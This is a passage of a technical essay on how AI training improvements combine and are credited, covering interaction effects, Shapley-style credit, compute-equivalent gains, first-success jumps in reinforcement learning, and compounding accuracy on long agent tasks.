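Training a specialist in one area may also improve the merged model in another. On Terminal Bench, NVIDIA's merged model beat its terminal teacher by four points, with a particularly clear lead on data science tasks, and NVIDIA suspects that training on office work helped. To confirm this, someone would have to repeat the distillation without the office teacher and see whether the lead disappears.

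## Counting what each improvement contributes

Developers usually find out what a change contributes by retraining the model without it. But the contribution depends on the rest of the recipe, and whether two changes reinforce each other or overlap can depend on the scale the developer uses to measure their effects.

### Whether two gains add up

Suppose a model scores $s_0$ at the start, $s_A$ with change A, $s_B$ with change B and $s_{AB}$ with both. The interaction is the joint gain minus the two separate gains:

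$$I = (s_{AB}-s_0)-(s_A-s_0)-(s_B-s_0) = s_{AB}-s_A-s_B+s_0.$$

The combination is additive if $I$ is zero, sub-additive if it is negative and super-additive if it is positive.

Percentage points are an awkward scale for adding gains near 100%. Say the model scores 80% at the start and 88% with either of two changes alone. Adding the two 8-point gains gives 96%, and adding a third of the same size would give 104%, which is impossible. A developer who adds points this way and measures 93.1% with both changes will probably conclude that they overlap, because the score is below 96%.

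Log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, have no ceiling. If two changes each raise a score from 80% to 88% on their own, each raises the odds of a correct answer from 4:1 to 7.3:1, multiplying them by 1.83. If the changes act independently, both together give odds of 13.4:1, or a score of 93.1%. That is 2.9 points below the 96% from adding the two 8-point gains, even though the gains add exactly in log-odds. A score of 95% falls between these two predictions, so it would be sub-additive in points and super-additive in log-odds.

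The better scale depends on how the changes work:

| What each change does, per 100 questions | Score with both |
|---|---|
| A and B fix different sets of 8 failures | 96% |
| Each multiplies the odds of success by 1.83 | 93.1% |
| Each fixes a random 40% of the failures | 92.8% |
| A and B fix the same 8 failures | 88% |

A developer who kept the per-question results can compare the questions A fixes with those B fixes, which shows more about their overlap than the total scores do.

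Suppose a model scores 40% at the start, 50% with either of two changes alone and 65% with both. Adding the two gains to the starting score gives 60%. Adding the gains in log-odds also gives 60%, because each change multiplies the odds by 1.5. The combination is therefore super-additive on both scales. This could happen if one change taught a coding model to write tests and the other taught it to repair code that fails them.

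Even so, the changes would be additive on a scale stretched so that the step from 40% to 50% equals the step from 50% to 65%. This kind of stretching cannot remove an interaction in which the same change helps one recipe and harms another. In the Salesforce experiments, for example, distillation helped an unprepared student but harmed one that had already been through RLVR.

Interactions are also harder to measure than gains. Each one combines four scores, so if the errors are independent, its standard error is twice that of a single score. If each score had a standard error of one point, the 2.9-point shortfall in the first example would be about 1.5 standard errors from zero, and the 5-point excess in the second would be 2.5.

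### Dividing the credit

A developer may want to know how much of the rise from 40% to 65% came from each change. Several reasonable methods give different answers:

| Method | Credit to A | Credit to B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test each change alone | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Add A, then B | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Add B, then A | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Leave one out | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Average over both orders | 12.5 | 12.5 | 25 |

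Leave-one-out credits add up to more than the total gain here because removing either change also loses the 5 points that depend on both. When changes overlap, the credits add up to less than the total gain, which may partly explain the small losses in ScaleRL's leave-one-out tests.

Adding changes in order always accounts for the whole gain, but it gives the joint effect to whichever change came last. The stage-by-stage gains in Rufus-Air are credits of this kind. Averaging over every possible order removes the dependence on order. For $n$ changes, the credit for change $i$ is

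$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\big(\text{score after adding } i - \text{score before adding } i\big).$$

Game theorists call this the Shapley value. It divides the total consistently, but no experiment the developer could run would give A's 12.5 points. A developer deciding whether to drop A from the finished recipe needs the leave-one-out figure of 15. The figure of 10 applies when deciding whether to add A to the old recipe.

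*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) gives a real example from AlphaCode, an earlier system for programming contests. AlphaCode's developers added six changes, one after another, to a 1-billion-parameter model that generated 1,000 candidate programs per problem.

| Change added | Problems solved | Credit in this order |
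|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | |
| Masked language modelling loss | 6.6% | −0.1 |
| Tempering | 7.7% | +1.1 |
| Tags and ratings | 6.8% | −0.9 |
| Value conditioning | 10.6% | +3.8 |
| GOLD | 12.4% | +1.8 |
| Clustering of candidate programs | 12.2% | −0.2 |

In the table, value conditioning accounts for more than two thirds of the 5.5-point gain. But it was added right after tags and ratings, which appear to have hurt performance, and the table doesn't show whether it would have added as much without them. The table covers only one of the 720 possible orders for adding the six changes.

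To calculate the average over orders exactly, a developer needs a score for every combination of changes, which takes $2^n$ training runs for $n$ changes. Six changes require 64 runs, ten require 1,024, and twenty require more than a million. One leave-one-out run in ScaleRL took 16,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, testing every combination of ten changes would take over 16 million GPU-hours, about 40 times what the whole ScaleRL project used.

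Other methods need fewer runs. For ten changes, leave-one-out tests need 11 runs, including the full recipe. Testing the baseline, every change alone and every pair takes 56 runs but misses effects that need three or more changes. A developer can estimate each change's average credit by adding the changes in 20 random orders, which takes at most 182 runs. Repeating runs with different seeds multiplies these numbers.

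### Converting gains into compute

Points on different benchmarks are not comparable, so Davidson and colleagues convert them into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. They take a model trained with compute $C$, add an enhancement and measure the new score. Then they estimate the training compute $C'$ that the same kind of model would need to reach that score without the enhancement. The gain is

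$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}.$$

One example is a verifier, a model that picks the best of many candidate solutions to a maths problem. Training it on feedback about each reasoning step, rather than only on the final answer, raised the score by about 8 points. A model with roughly 200 times the pretraining compute had scored 20 points higher. If multiplying compute by a given factor always adds the same number of points, the 8-point gain is equivalent to using $200^{8/20} \approx 8$ times the compute.

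The compute-equivalent gain depends as much on the benchmark as on the enhancement. If 200 times the compute had added only 10 points, the same 8-point improvement would have been equivalent to $200^{8/10} \approx 69$ times the compute. A large gain can therefore mean that the enhancement works well or that extra pretraining hardly helps. The measure has no meaning on tasks that models of any size can't do without the enhancement.

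Davidson and colleagues found that most of the enhancements they surveyed were worth more than 5 times the training compute, and some more than 20 times. But many of these did not change the model's weights at all:

| Enhancement | What changes | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | prompt | over 26 on one benchmark, lower on others |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | prompt | over 9 on many benchmarks |
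| A verifier choosing among 100 answers | attempts per question, plus a trained verifier | over 26 on a maths benchmark |
| Toolformer | weights and access to tools | over 20 on facts, maths and dates |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | weights | about 10 |
| Fine-tuning on self-written, checked code puzzles | weights | over 22 |
| InstructGPT | weights | over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many language tests |

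Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own but took scores from other papers, where researchers may have chosen benchmarks that suited their methods. Some of the larger models in the comparisons also had too little training data for their size, which made extra compute look less useful and the enhancements more valuable. The estimated gain from chain-of-thought prompting was much smaller with data from newer models. The estimates are useful evidence that post-training can have large effects while using little compute, but the individual values are rough.

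The value for InstructGPT also shows how multiplying gains can extend an estimate beyond what was tested. Supervised fine-tuning was worth over 30 times the compute, and RLHF was worth another 130 times, so the product is 3,900. This assumes that the factor of 30 would still hold well beyond the largest model in the study. The score was also based on human preferences, which RLHF trains models to satisfy.

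### Why ten small gains may not multiply

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that AI companies often find changes worth about 1.2 times the compute, sometimes 2 times and occasionally 10, as quoted in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. Ten independent gains of 1.2 would give

$$1.2^{10} \approx 6.2.$$

Ten improvements that were each worth 1.2 times the compute would attract little notice alone, but together they would be worth about six times the compute. Small errors in the estimates also multiply. If noise and selection had made true gains of 1.1 look like 1.2, the real total would be only 2.6.

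Overlap reduces the product further. Suppose one change removes easy problems before reinforcement learning starts, and another drops them during the run. Both save compute that would have gone to the same problems, so the second saves much less once the first is in place. If all ten changes removed the same waste, their combined gain would still be 1.2. If the logarithm of each change's gain were 80% of the previous one's, the combined gain would be about 2.3. Davidson and colleagues suspect that returns diminish like this, but they found too few studies that tested enhancements both separately and together.

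The most detailed test comes from pretraining. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) took a small modern Transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Multiplying the separate results for four components predicted that the model would need 3.55 times as much compute without them. When the researchers replaced all four at once, it needed 1.33 times as much.

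They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the network design that Transformers replaced, and measured a gain of 7.9 instead of the predicted 21.7. This adds little independent evidence, because the comparison includes the same four components and the prediction is too high by almost the same factor. The size of the shortfall is also uncertain. The 1.33 comes from curves fitted across many model sizes, while individual training curves give 2.7, which is much closer to the prediction.

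The separate results came from leave-one-out tests, so this is not proof of diminishing returns. The same thing happened with the recipe that rose from 40% to 65%, where the leave-one-out credits added up to more than the total. Gundlach and colleagues compare such a test to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run far worse than in a Model T. The newer components seem to depend on each other, so a team that had added them to the old model one at a time would probably have measured smaller gains. Multiplying the separate gains overstates the total if they come from leave-one-out tests of parts that depend on each other, or from testing changes alone when their effects overlap.

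### Gains that change with scale

The product also assumes that a gain of 1.2 in a small experiment is still 1.2 in a large training run. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a statistical study of published models, allowed for changes in how steeply performance improves with scale and found their effect negligible. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, however, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9 times to 29 times as the target loss became harder to reach. Their fitted curves imply that the advantage roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute.

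Extrapolating the experiments to 2023 training budgets gives an estimated total gain of 3,360 times over the LSTM. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from two changes whose value grows with scale: the Transformer and a better balance between model size and amount of data. But the 2023 budgets were tens of thousands of times larger than those of the experiments, and a 25% change in the difference between the two slopes could lower the total to 485 times or raise it to 35,860 times.

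The rate of progress then depends on the model used as the baseline. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, developers train the same Transformer design with more and more compute. Its compute-equivalent gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, but its gain over a slightly older Transformer stays at 2, so the rate of progress is zero.

Something similar can happen in reinforcement learning. For the two invented recipes that crossed at about 3,400 GPU-hours, the compute-equivalent gain of switching from the fast one to the slow one is:

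| GPU-hours on the slow recipe | GPU-hours for the fast recipe to match it | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 540 | 0.5 |
| 4,000 | 6,500 | 1.6 |
| 8,000 | impossible | undefined |

At 8,000 hours the slow recipe scores above the fast recipe's asymptote, so no amount of compute would let the fast recipe catch up.

How far real post-training gains behave like this is unknown. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* says that reinforcement learning gains probably grow with scale, partly because small models plateau far lower than large ones, but notes that no study has measured the compute-equivalent gain of reinforcement learning across scales, as Gundlach and colleagues did for pretraining.

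### Post-training's share of progress

The best attempt to isolate a recent post-training gain is Epoch AI's 2025 *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. It fits a curve of benchmark scores against pretraining compute for OpenAI's GPT models, then uses the curve to estimate how much compute a GPT model would need to match reasoning models such as o1. On GPQA, matching o1 would take about 9 times GPT-4o's compute. Across several benchmarks and models, the central estimate is about 10 times, with a range from 1 to 100.

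Part of this gain comes from thinking longer at test time. Epoch AI separates the effects of training and longer thinking using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking, and finds that they contribute about equally. Splitting a factor of 10 equally gives about 3.2 for each, since $3.2 \times 3.2 \approx 10$. The training factor still includes some effect of longer output, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet even with extended thinking off. The split also assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is just Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training, which Anthropic has not confirmed.

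*Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* gives training a smaller role. It compares models before and after reinforcement learning at the same output length and finds that training added only 6 points on hard problems from the MATH benchmark. But training also taught the model to make good use of reasoning up to 30 times as long. Much of the gain needs both the training and the longer reasoning, so the share credited to training depends on which one the analyst adds first.

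Estimates of yearly progress are wider still, and most of them mix pretraining with post-training:

- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that put the improvement in algorithmic efficiency at roughly 2 to 6 times a year.
- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for newer models that match older ones with less compute. These direct comparisons give anything from 2 to 400 times a year, with a central estimate of 10.
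- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the models that reach each level of capability with the least compute.

Distillation can inflate such figures because analysts usually leave out the compute used to train the teacher. The gain is real for the student's developer, but it doesn't mean anyone could have reached the same score from scratch with so little compute.

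Epoch AI guesses in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that all training improvements together produce a roughly tenfold gain each year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50 times. For post-training alone, it lists only one yearly figure, Anthropic's informal and unexplained estimate of a threefold gain. Epoch AI considers the public data on post-training compute too limited to establish a trend.

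SemiAnalysis claims that OpenAI kept the same base model for 18 months. If this is right, post-training accounted for all of the company's capability gains in that period. The claim is unconfirmed, and Epoch AI thinks it very possible that o3 was built on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. Even if true, the claim describes only one company at a time when its pretraining had stalled.

A direct measurement would take at least four models, made by applying an old and a new post-training recipe to both an old and a new base model. Comparing the four would give the gain from the new recipe, the gain from the new base model, and the interaction between them. None of the estimates above comes from such an experiment.

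## Jumps that occur when training first finds successes

Two changes interact most strongly when one cannot work without the other. For example, in reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, the model learns nothing from a question if every attempt at it fails. An earlier training stage that raises the success rate from almost zero to low may barely change a benchmark score, but it can give the model successful attempts to learn from in the next stage.

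### How often a rare success turns up

If a model solves a question with probability $p$, a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success with probability $1-(1-p)^{16}$. Suppose each update uses 256 questions that are all equally hard:

| Success rate | Groups with a signal | Questions with a signal, out of 256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.016% | 0.04 |
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 0.4 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 4 |
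| 1% | 15% | 38 |
| 10% | 81% | 209 |

At a success rate of 0.01%, about two in three updates contain no successes. An earlier stage that raises the rate from 0.01% to 1% adds one point to a benchmark of such questions, a gain too small for most evaluations to detect, but it gives the next stage about 90 times as many useful questions.

Each success also makes further successes more likely. In a simplified model, a single number $z$ determines how often the model uses the one strategy that works, with $p = \sigma(z)$. Training moves $z$ along the gradient of $p$, which is $p(1-p)$, and moving $z$ changes $p$ by another factor of $p(1-p)$:

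$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. For a small starting rate, the time to reach 50% is roughly proportional to $1/p$. If a model that starts at 1% takes 100 updates to reach 50%, one that starts at 0.01% takes about 9,300, and it spends all but the last 100 of them below 1%. Its curve looks flat for nearly the whole run and then shoots up, although the training rule never changes.

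Real runs are more complicated because standard GRPO enlarges the update from a lone success, and training on other questions can raise the success rate on a given question. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) offers a fuller theory, in which the plateau and the sudden rise both result from how the gradient changes during training.

### A puzzle that no attempt solved

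In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) produced such a jump on tasks that no model could have seen before. They based a small programming language on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. In one family of puzzles, called HAS, the program must accept every tape that contains a given sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, solved none of the 100 test puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each (pass@128).

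The team then trained it on 742 other HAS puzzles, with 48 puzzles per update and 16 attempts at each. They compared several recipes:

| Recipe | Result on HAS |
|---|---|
| Pass-or-fail reward from the start | no progress |
| Partial credit for each test case passed | stalls after about 100 updates, with under 0.01% of attempts fully correct |
| Partial credit, then pass-or-fail | under 1% for about 450 updates, then a sudden rise to nearly 100% |
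| Basic puzzles, then a related family, then HAS | nearly complete mastery |
| Basic puzzles, then an unrelated family, then HAS | stays low |

Models trained with only partial credit or only the pass-or-fail reward solved almost none of the problems in the family, while models trained with both solved all of them. A developer who tested the two rewards separately would have dropped both, but a leave-one-out test on the finished recipe would show a loss of nearly 100 points from removing either one.

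Training probably produced a few successes during the flat stretch. If the success rate had stayed at 0.01%, the roughly 346,000 attempts in those 450 updates would have included about 35 successes. But to a developer who stopped after 300 updates, the run would have looked like a failure, and a curve fitted to those updates would not have predicted the later rise.

A second experiment shows a similar jump with a pass-or-fail reward that gives no partial credit. The task was to write programs that simulate balls bouncing inside moving or rotating shapes, and the starting model could already solve a few of the basic cases. The success rate during training stayed near zero until about update 200, then climbed to around 70%. The trained model also solved 60 to 70% of tasks that combined features it had only practised separately, up from almost none. It still scored near zero on tasks with a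 different kind of motion, such as a path that repeats exactly.

Sun and colleagues call these jumps "grokking". The word originally described a model that memorises its training examples and only much later begins to generalise. Here the training score itself stays flat before the jump, so the explanation for ordinary grokking may not apply.

The jumps may be so sharp because every puzzle in a family needs much the same strategy, so the model learns to solve them all at around the same time. A broad training set involves many skills that the model learns at different times, so its average performance could rise smoothly. This explanation is an inference, but it would fit the smooth curves in the ScaleRL study.

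### The curve of DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a well-known example of reasoning that emerged during reinforcement learning, but its training curve doesn't show a jump when the model first found successes. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 updates, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question. At a 15.6% success rate, 93% of groups of 16 attempts contain both successes and failures, so the model could learn from questions of that difficulty from the first update.

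The curve jumps clearly at update 8,200. DeepSeek attributes the jump to its doubling of the length limit at that point, from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. Attempts that had been too long to finish could then reach an answer and earn a reward.

The model's use of the word "wait" while reasoning did increase rather suddenly. It was rare early in training, occasional between updates 4,000 and 7,000, and far more common after update 8,000. This increase came so close to the change in the length limit that the two are hard to separate. Some individual problems may also have gone from never solved to solved, but a curve of average scores can't show this.

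The same method worked less well on a weaker base. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of replications, reports that DeepSeek's reinforcement learning run on Qwen2.5-32B-Base scored 47.0% on AIME 2024. Fine-tuning the same base model on R1's solutions gave 72.6%, so the model evidently gained more from those solutions than it had from its own attempts in that run. Xiaomi's smaller MiMo-7B-RL-Zero reached 56.4% with a different base and recipe, which shows that size was not the only limit.

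### Mid-training as preparation

Mid-training supplies such text before post-training begins. The developer continues ordinary next-token training for a while on material rich in worked maths, code and science. Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, tested this at IBM on seven base models with 3 to 24 billion parameters, using about 27 billion tokens each. They then ran reinforcement learning on most of the mid-trained models and, for comparison, directly on four of the base models. Three of those four made almost no progress on AIME:

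| AIME 2024 | Base | Reinforcement learning alone | Mid-training alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3 8B | 0.5 | near zero | 37.2 | 40.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.1 | near zero | 16.5 | 20.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.0 | near zero | 28.9 | 32.9 |

The fourth, Nemotron-H 8B, made moderate progress without mid-training. Runwal and colleagues suggest that its pretraining had included stronger mathematical material.

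The near-zero results fit the threshold's prediction, but the choice of training questions contributed to them. The team selected maths questions that the mid-trained Granite model had solved exactly once in 16 attempts. These questions are almost ideal for training that model but probably far too hard for a base model that solves one AIME problem in 200. The base models might have started improving with easier questions. Mid-training also produced most of the AIME gain directly, and reinforcement learning added only three or four points.

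The science results show the interaction more clearly. The team gave Llama 3.1 two versions of mid-training, followed by the same reinforcement learning on maths and code:

| Mid-training data | GPQA before reinforcement learning | GPQA after |
|---|---|---|
| Maths and code | 19.5 | 23.1 |
| Maths, code and science | 21.0 | 34.0 |

Adding science text raised the score by only 1.5 points before the later stage, but that stage then added 13.0 points instead of the 3.5 it added without that text, an interaction of about 9 points. The interaction was 7 points for Granite and 4 for Mistral, where the science text had also raised the score more before that stage.

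However, this may not be a first-success effect. GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing scores 25%, and both Llama checkpoints began below that. Many of their answers must have been unfinished or in the wrong format, and reinforcement learning may have mainly taught the model to finish its answers and format them correctly. The scores after reinforcement learning also come from the best checkpoint of each run, which favours lucky results.

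The full pipeline raised these three models' average scores across six benchmarks from 7–11 to 30–42. IBM Research's *How an extra training step can unlock AI's reasoning power* calls this an advantage of 29 to 42 points over reinforcement learning alone, but in the paper those numbers are the final average scores.

Its table also shows that the score straight after a stage can mislead. On 200 MATH-500 problems, Nemotron-H fell from 66.6% to 61.6% after mid-training, then reached 83.0% after reinforcement learning. A team that judged mid-training by the first change alone would have rejected it. The fall may have come from a 7,680-token limit, since the model's answers had become four times as long. In the paper's main evaluation, the same mid-training raised the model's MATH-500 score from 49.5% to 76.6%.

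In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided many of these complications by training 100-million-parameter models from scratch on artificial word problems. They set each problem's difficulty by its number of arithmetic operations. Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. With total compute held equal, mid-training on problems with 11 to 14 operations followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on problems with 15 to 20 operations.

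Spending a fifth of the compute on reinforcement learning gave the highest pass@1 on problems with 11 to 14 operations, but a larger share worked better on the longest problems.

They also measured how much pretraining data from a new setting a model needs before reinforcement learning can transfer a skill to it. The models learned long problems in one setting, such as animals in a zoo, and saw only two-operation problems in another, such as teachers in a school. When the second setting made up 0.1% of pretraining or less, reinforcement learning failed to transfer the skill. At 1%, the model learned to solve even 20-operation problems there. A difference of less than one percentage point in the pretraining data therefore determined whether reinforcement learning worked, though the 1% figure comes from small models and may not hold elsewhere.

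Mid-training helps less when the base model is already good at the task. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* reports that NVIDIA used 65.4 billion tokens of mid-training for software engineering. After identical fine-tuning, the models with and without mid-training scored about the same in NVIDIA's standard coding set-up, because the model already did well there without it. The comparison was made before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show whether mid-training improved results after that stage.

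### New ability or existing ability

Researchers disagree about whether a jump like the one on HAS gives a model a new ability or makes an existing one more reliable. Yue and colleagues argued for the second view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). According to Sun and colleagues' summary, models trained with RLVR beat their base models when each had one attempt (pass@1), but the base models matched or beat them when both had many attempts. On this view, the base model could already find the solutions, and training only made it find them in fewer attempts.

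*ProRL* (2025), by Liu and colleagues, reported the opposite after unusually long reinforcement learning. The clearest gains came on tasks where the base model did badly, such as puzzles with letters arranged in a grid.

In his post for Interconnects, Lambert holds what he calls the elicitation view, that post-training mostly extracts and amplifies behaviour the model learned in pretraining. His best evidence is that reinforcement learning on a few thousand maths prompts can improve a model more than fine-tuning on millions of worked solutions, which would be surprising if training had to build the skill from nothing. He accepts that post-training can also teach new skills, but thinks it is hard to tell when a skill is entirely new.

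Zhang and colleagues argue that the two camps disagree because they tested different kinds of task. In their experiments, reinforcement learning on problems with 2 to 10 operations, which pretraining had covered, raised pass@1 but never pass@128. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond that range, raised pass@128 on harder problems by up to 42%. Yue and colleagues used the kinds of maths and coding tests that pretraining covers well, while *ProRL*'s strongest results came from unusual puzzles. This explanation is convincing only up to a point, because it rests on tiny models trained only on arithmetic.

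Pass@k can settle only part of the dispute. A rise in pass@128 shows that the trained model solves problems that the old one almost never solved within 128 attempts, but it can't show that the old model had no chance of solving them. A model that fails a problem 128 times in a row could still have a true success rate as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Even zero successes in 12,800 attempts (128 at each of 100 puzzles) would be consistent with an average rate of about 0.02%.

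More attempts would lower these limits but never to zero, because a language model gives almost every text some tiny probability. In practice, whether an ability is new depends on how many attempts the base model would need. If it would need a billion, the ability is new for any user, even if the model could technically have produced the solution before.

A high pass@k for the base model can mislead too. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would get a given problem right at least once in 128 attempts about 12% of the time. Zhang and colleagues guard against this by counting a solution only if every step is correct. The average can also stay the same when a model learns to solve some problems but loses the ability to solve others, so a fair comparison needs results for each problem.

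*PRISM* provides some newer evidence that reinforcement learning expands the range of problems a model can solve. During training, the Granite model gradually began to solve coding problems that it had failed in all 16 earlier attempts. But a model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 44% chance of failing it 16 times in a row, so Granite could already solve some of these problems occasionally.

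The paper also compares changes in the weights. Mid-training changed over 90% of them by more than 1%, and reinforcement learning only about 5%. Reinforcement learning changed the base models' weights by a similarly small amount but helped them far less, so the size of the change is a poor guide to what a model has gained and is at most weak evidence for elicitation.

The HAS result is the strongest evidence here that reinforcement learning can do more than increase the rate of successes that were already frequent. The model could already write programs and earn partial credit, so the result doesn't show that training created a skill from nothing. Together with the 1% result, it suggests that reinforcement learning can combine component skills a model already has into solutions it would otherwise practically never have produced, but works poorly when those skills are missing.

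### Making the first success easier to find

The threshold depends on the recipe as well as the model. Partial credit lowers it by giving some failed attempts higher rewards than others, as in Scale AI's tool-use training. When Zhang and colleagues added credit for correct steps, pass@1 on their longest problems rose by 4 to 5%. But partial credit can also leave a model stuck producing partly correct answers, as it did on HAS until the team switched to the strict reward.

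Starting with easier tasks works if they exercise the same skill as the harder ones. The task family that prepared the model for HAS also involved finding patterns on the tape. The family that didn't help was about equally difficult, but it required reading the colours as a binary number and checking whether that number was large enough. Zhang and colleagues recommend training on problems that a model usually fails but sometimes solves within many attempts, and choosing them afresh as it improves, which a single round of difficulty filtering at the start can't do.

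A developer can raise the success rate directly by giving the model the first steps of a solution as a hint, then shortening the hint as the model improves. Sun and colleagues tried something similar by showing the model which test cases its program had failed and letting it continue. When they combined this feedback with replaying earlier successes, the jump came earlier, but training was less stable and the model often stuck to its original wrong program. With replay alone, the jump also came earlier, but the model improved more slowly afterward than in the ordinary run.

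Making more attempts is the simplest remedy, but it often takes the most compute. At a success rate of 1%, 69 attempts give an even chance of at least one success, but at 0.01% it takes about 6,900. Larger groups don't help with such rare successes unless the total number of attempts also grows. At a rate of 0.01%, 4,096 attempts yield 0.4 successes on average, whether a developer makes 16 attempts at each of 256 questions or 512 at each of 8. Partial credit or a hint that raises the rate a hundredfold takes far less compute than making more attempts.

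These methods don't work for every task. On PREPEND, a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, partial credit rose a little and then stalled, and the model never produced a full solution. At the end of the partial-credit phase, the model's rate of full solutions on PREPEND looked almost the same as on HAS, so a developer could not have predicted from that rate alone which family was about to become solvable.

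## Jumps that come from long tasks, scoring rules and release timing

A benchmark score can also jump when nothing abrupt happens in training. If an agent has to get 50 steps right in a row, a slightly lower error rate per step makes it much more likely to finish. All-or-nothing scoring can make such a gain look more sudden than it was. A developer can also make gradual progress look sudden by releasing months of small improvements at once.

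### How small gains compound over many steps

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right with probability $p$, the steps are independent, and it can't repair a mistake. It then completes $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. For 50 steps this is 36% at $p = 98\%$, 61% at 99% and 78% at 99.5%. The number of steps that the agent completes half the time is

$$H_{50} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p} \approx \frac{0.69}{1-p},$$

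so halving the error rate doubles the length. Five improvements that each cut errors by 13% are enough, since $0.87^5 \approx 0.50$:

| Improvements made | Errors per 100 steps | 50-step tasks completed | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 36% | 34 steps |
| 1 | 1.74 | 42% | 39 steps |
| 2 | 1.51 | 47% | 45 steps |
| 3 | 1.32 | 52% | 52 steps |
| 4 | 1.15 | 56% | 60 steps |
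| 5 | 1.00 | 61% | 69 steps |

On a test of single steps, all five improvements together add one point, and the first adds only a quarter of a point. By Miller's formula, a developer would need about 43,000 single-step questions per version to detect the first improvement, but only about 1,400 tasks of 50 steps. The gain is much easier to see in the results of the longer tasks, but they don't save compute because they contain 70,000 steps in total.

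Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested long tasks that need no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list that paired words with numbers, then told it which words' numbers to look up and add to a running total. When the models had to do the whole sum in one turn, GPT-5 could handle 2,176 words with at least 80% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 could handle 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro could handle 120. By the formula, these lengths correspond to step accuracies of 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.81%. The three models would score almost the same on a test of single additions, yet GPT-5 could handle a sum 18 times as long as Gemini's.

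### When mistakes are not independent

The formula assumes constant accuracy, but in another of Sinha's experiments accuracy fell over time. The models received one word per turn and had to give the new total without reasoning first. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first turn but fell below 50% within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% would have taken 69 turns to fall that far.

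To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong. The more errors a model's history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Larger models handled long histories better, but not histories full of errors. Qwen3 models that Alibaba had trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering stayed accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this training makes a model less likely to continue whatever pattern is in its context. But the reasoning models' earlier reasoning was also left out of their context, and hiding the history from ordinary models helped too, so leaving material out may explain part of the effect. Either way, fixing this problem can greatly lengthen the tasks a model completes without changing its nearly perfect score on single steps.

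Mistakes also matter less if the agent fixes them. If it catches and fixes a share $c$ of its errors, the rate of uncorrected errors is $(1-p)(1-c)$. Raising $c$ from 90% to 95% halves this rate, as would making half as many errors.

There is some evidence that this has happened. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). An agent's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the agent completes half the time. When METR read transcripts of failed attempts, it found that newer models adapted to their mistakes much better than an older GPT-4, which tended to repeat actions that hadn't worked. The paper attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to this improved ability to adapt and to greater reliability.

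Failures on real tasks are also strongly correlated. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR usually runs each task six times. If every run had been an independent coin toss, only about 3% of the tasks would have had the same result all six times.

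This weakens compounding. Suppose the agent has a 50% success rate on the tasks with mixed results, so that it completes half of all the tasks. Halving its rate of random slips raises its success rate on the mixed tasks to 71%, but its overall score only to 57%, because the tasks it always fails need something other than fewer slips. An improvement that supplies a missing skill could make the agent succeed every time on some of those tasks.

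### How strongly the gains compound on real tasks

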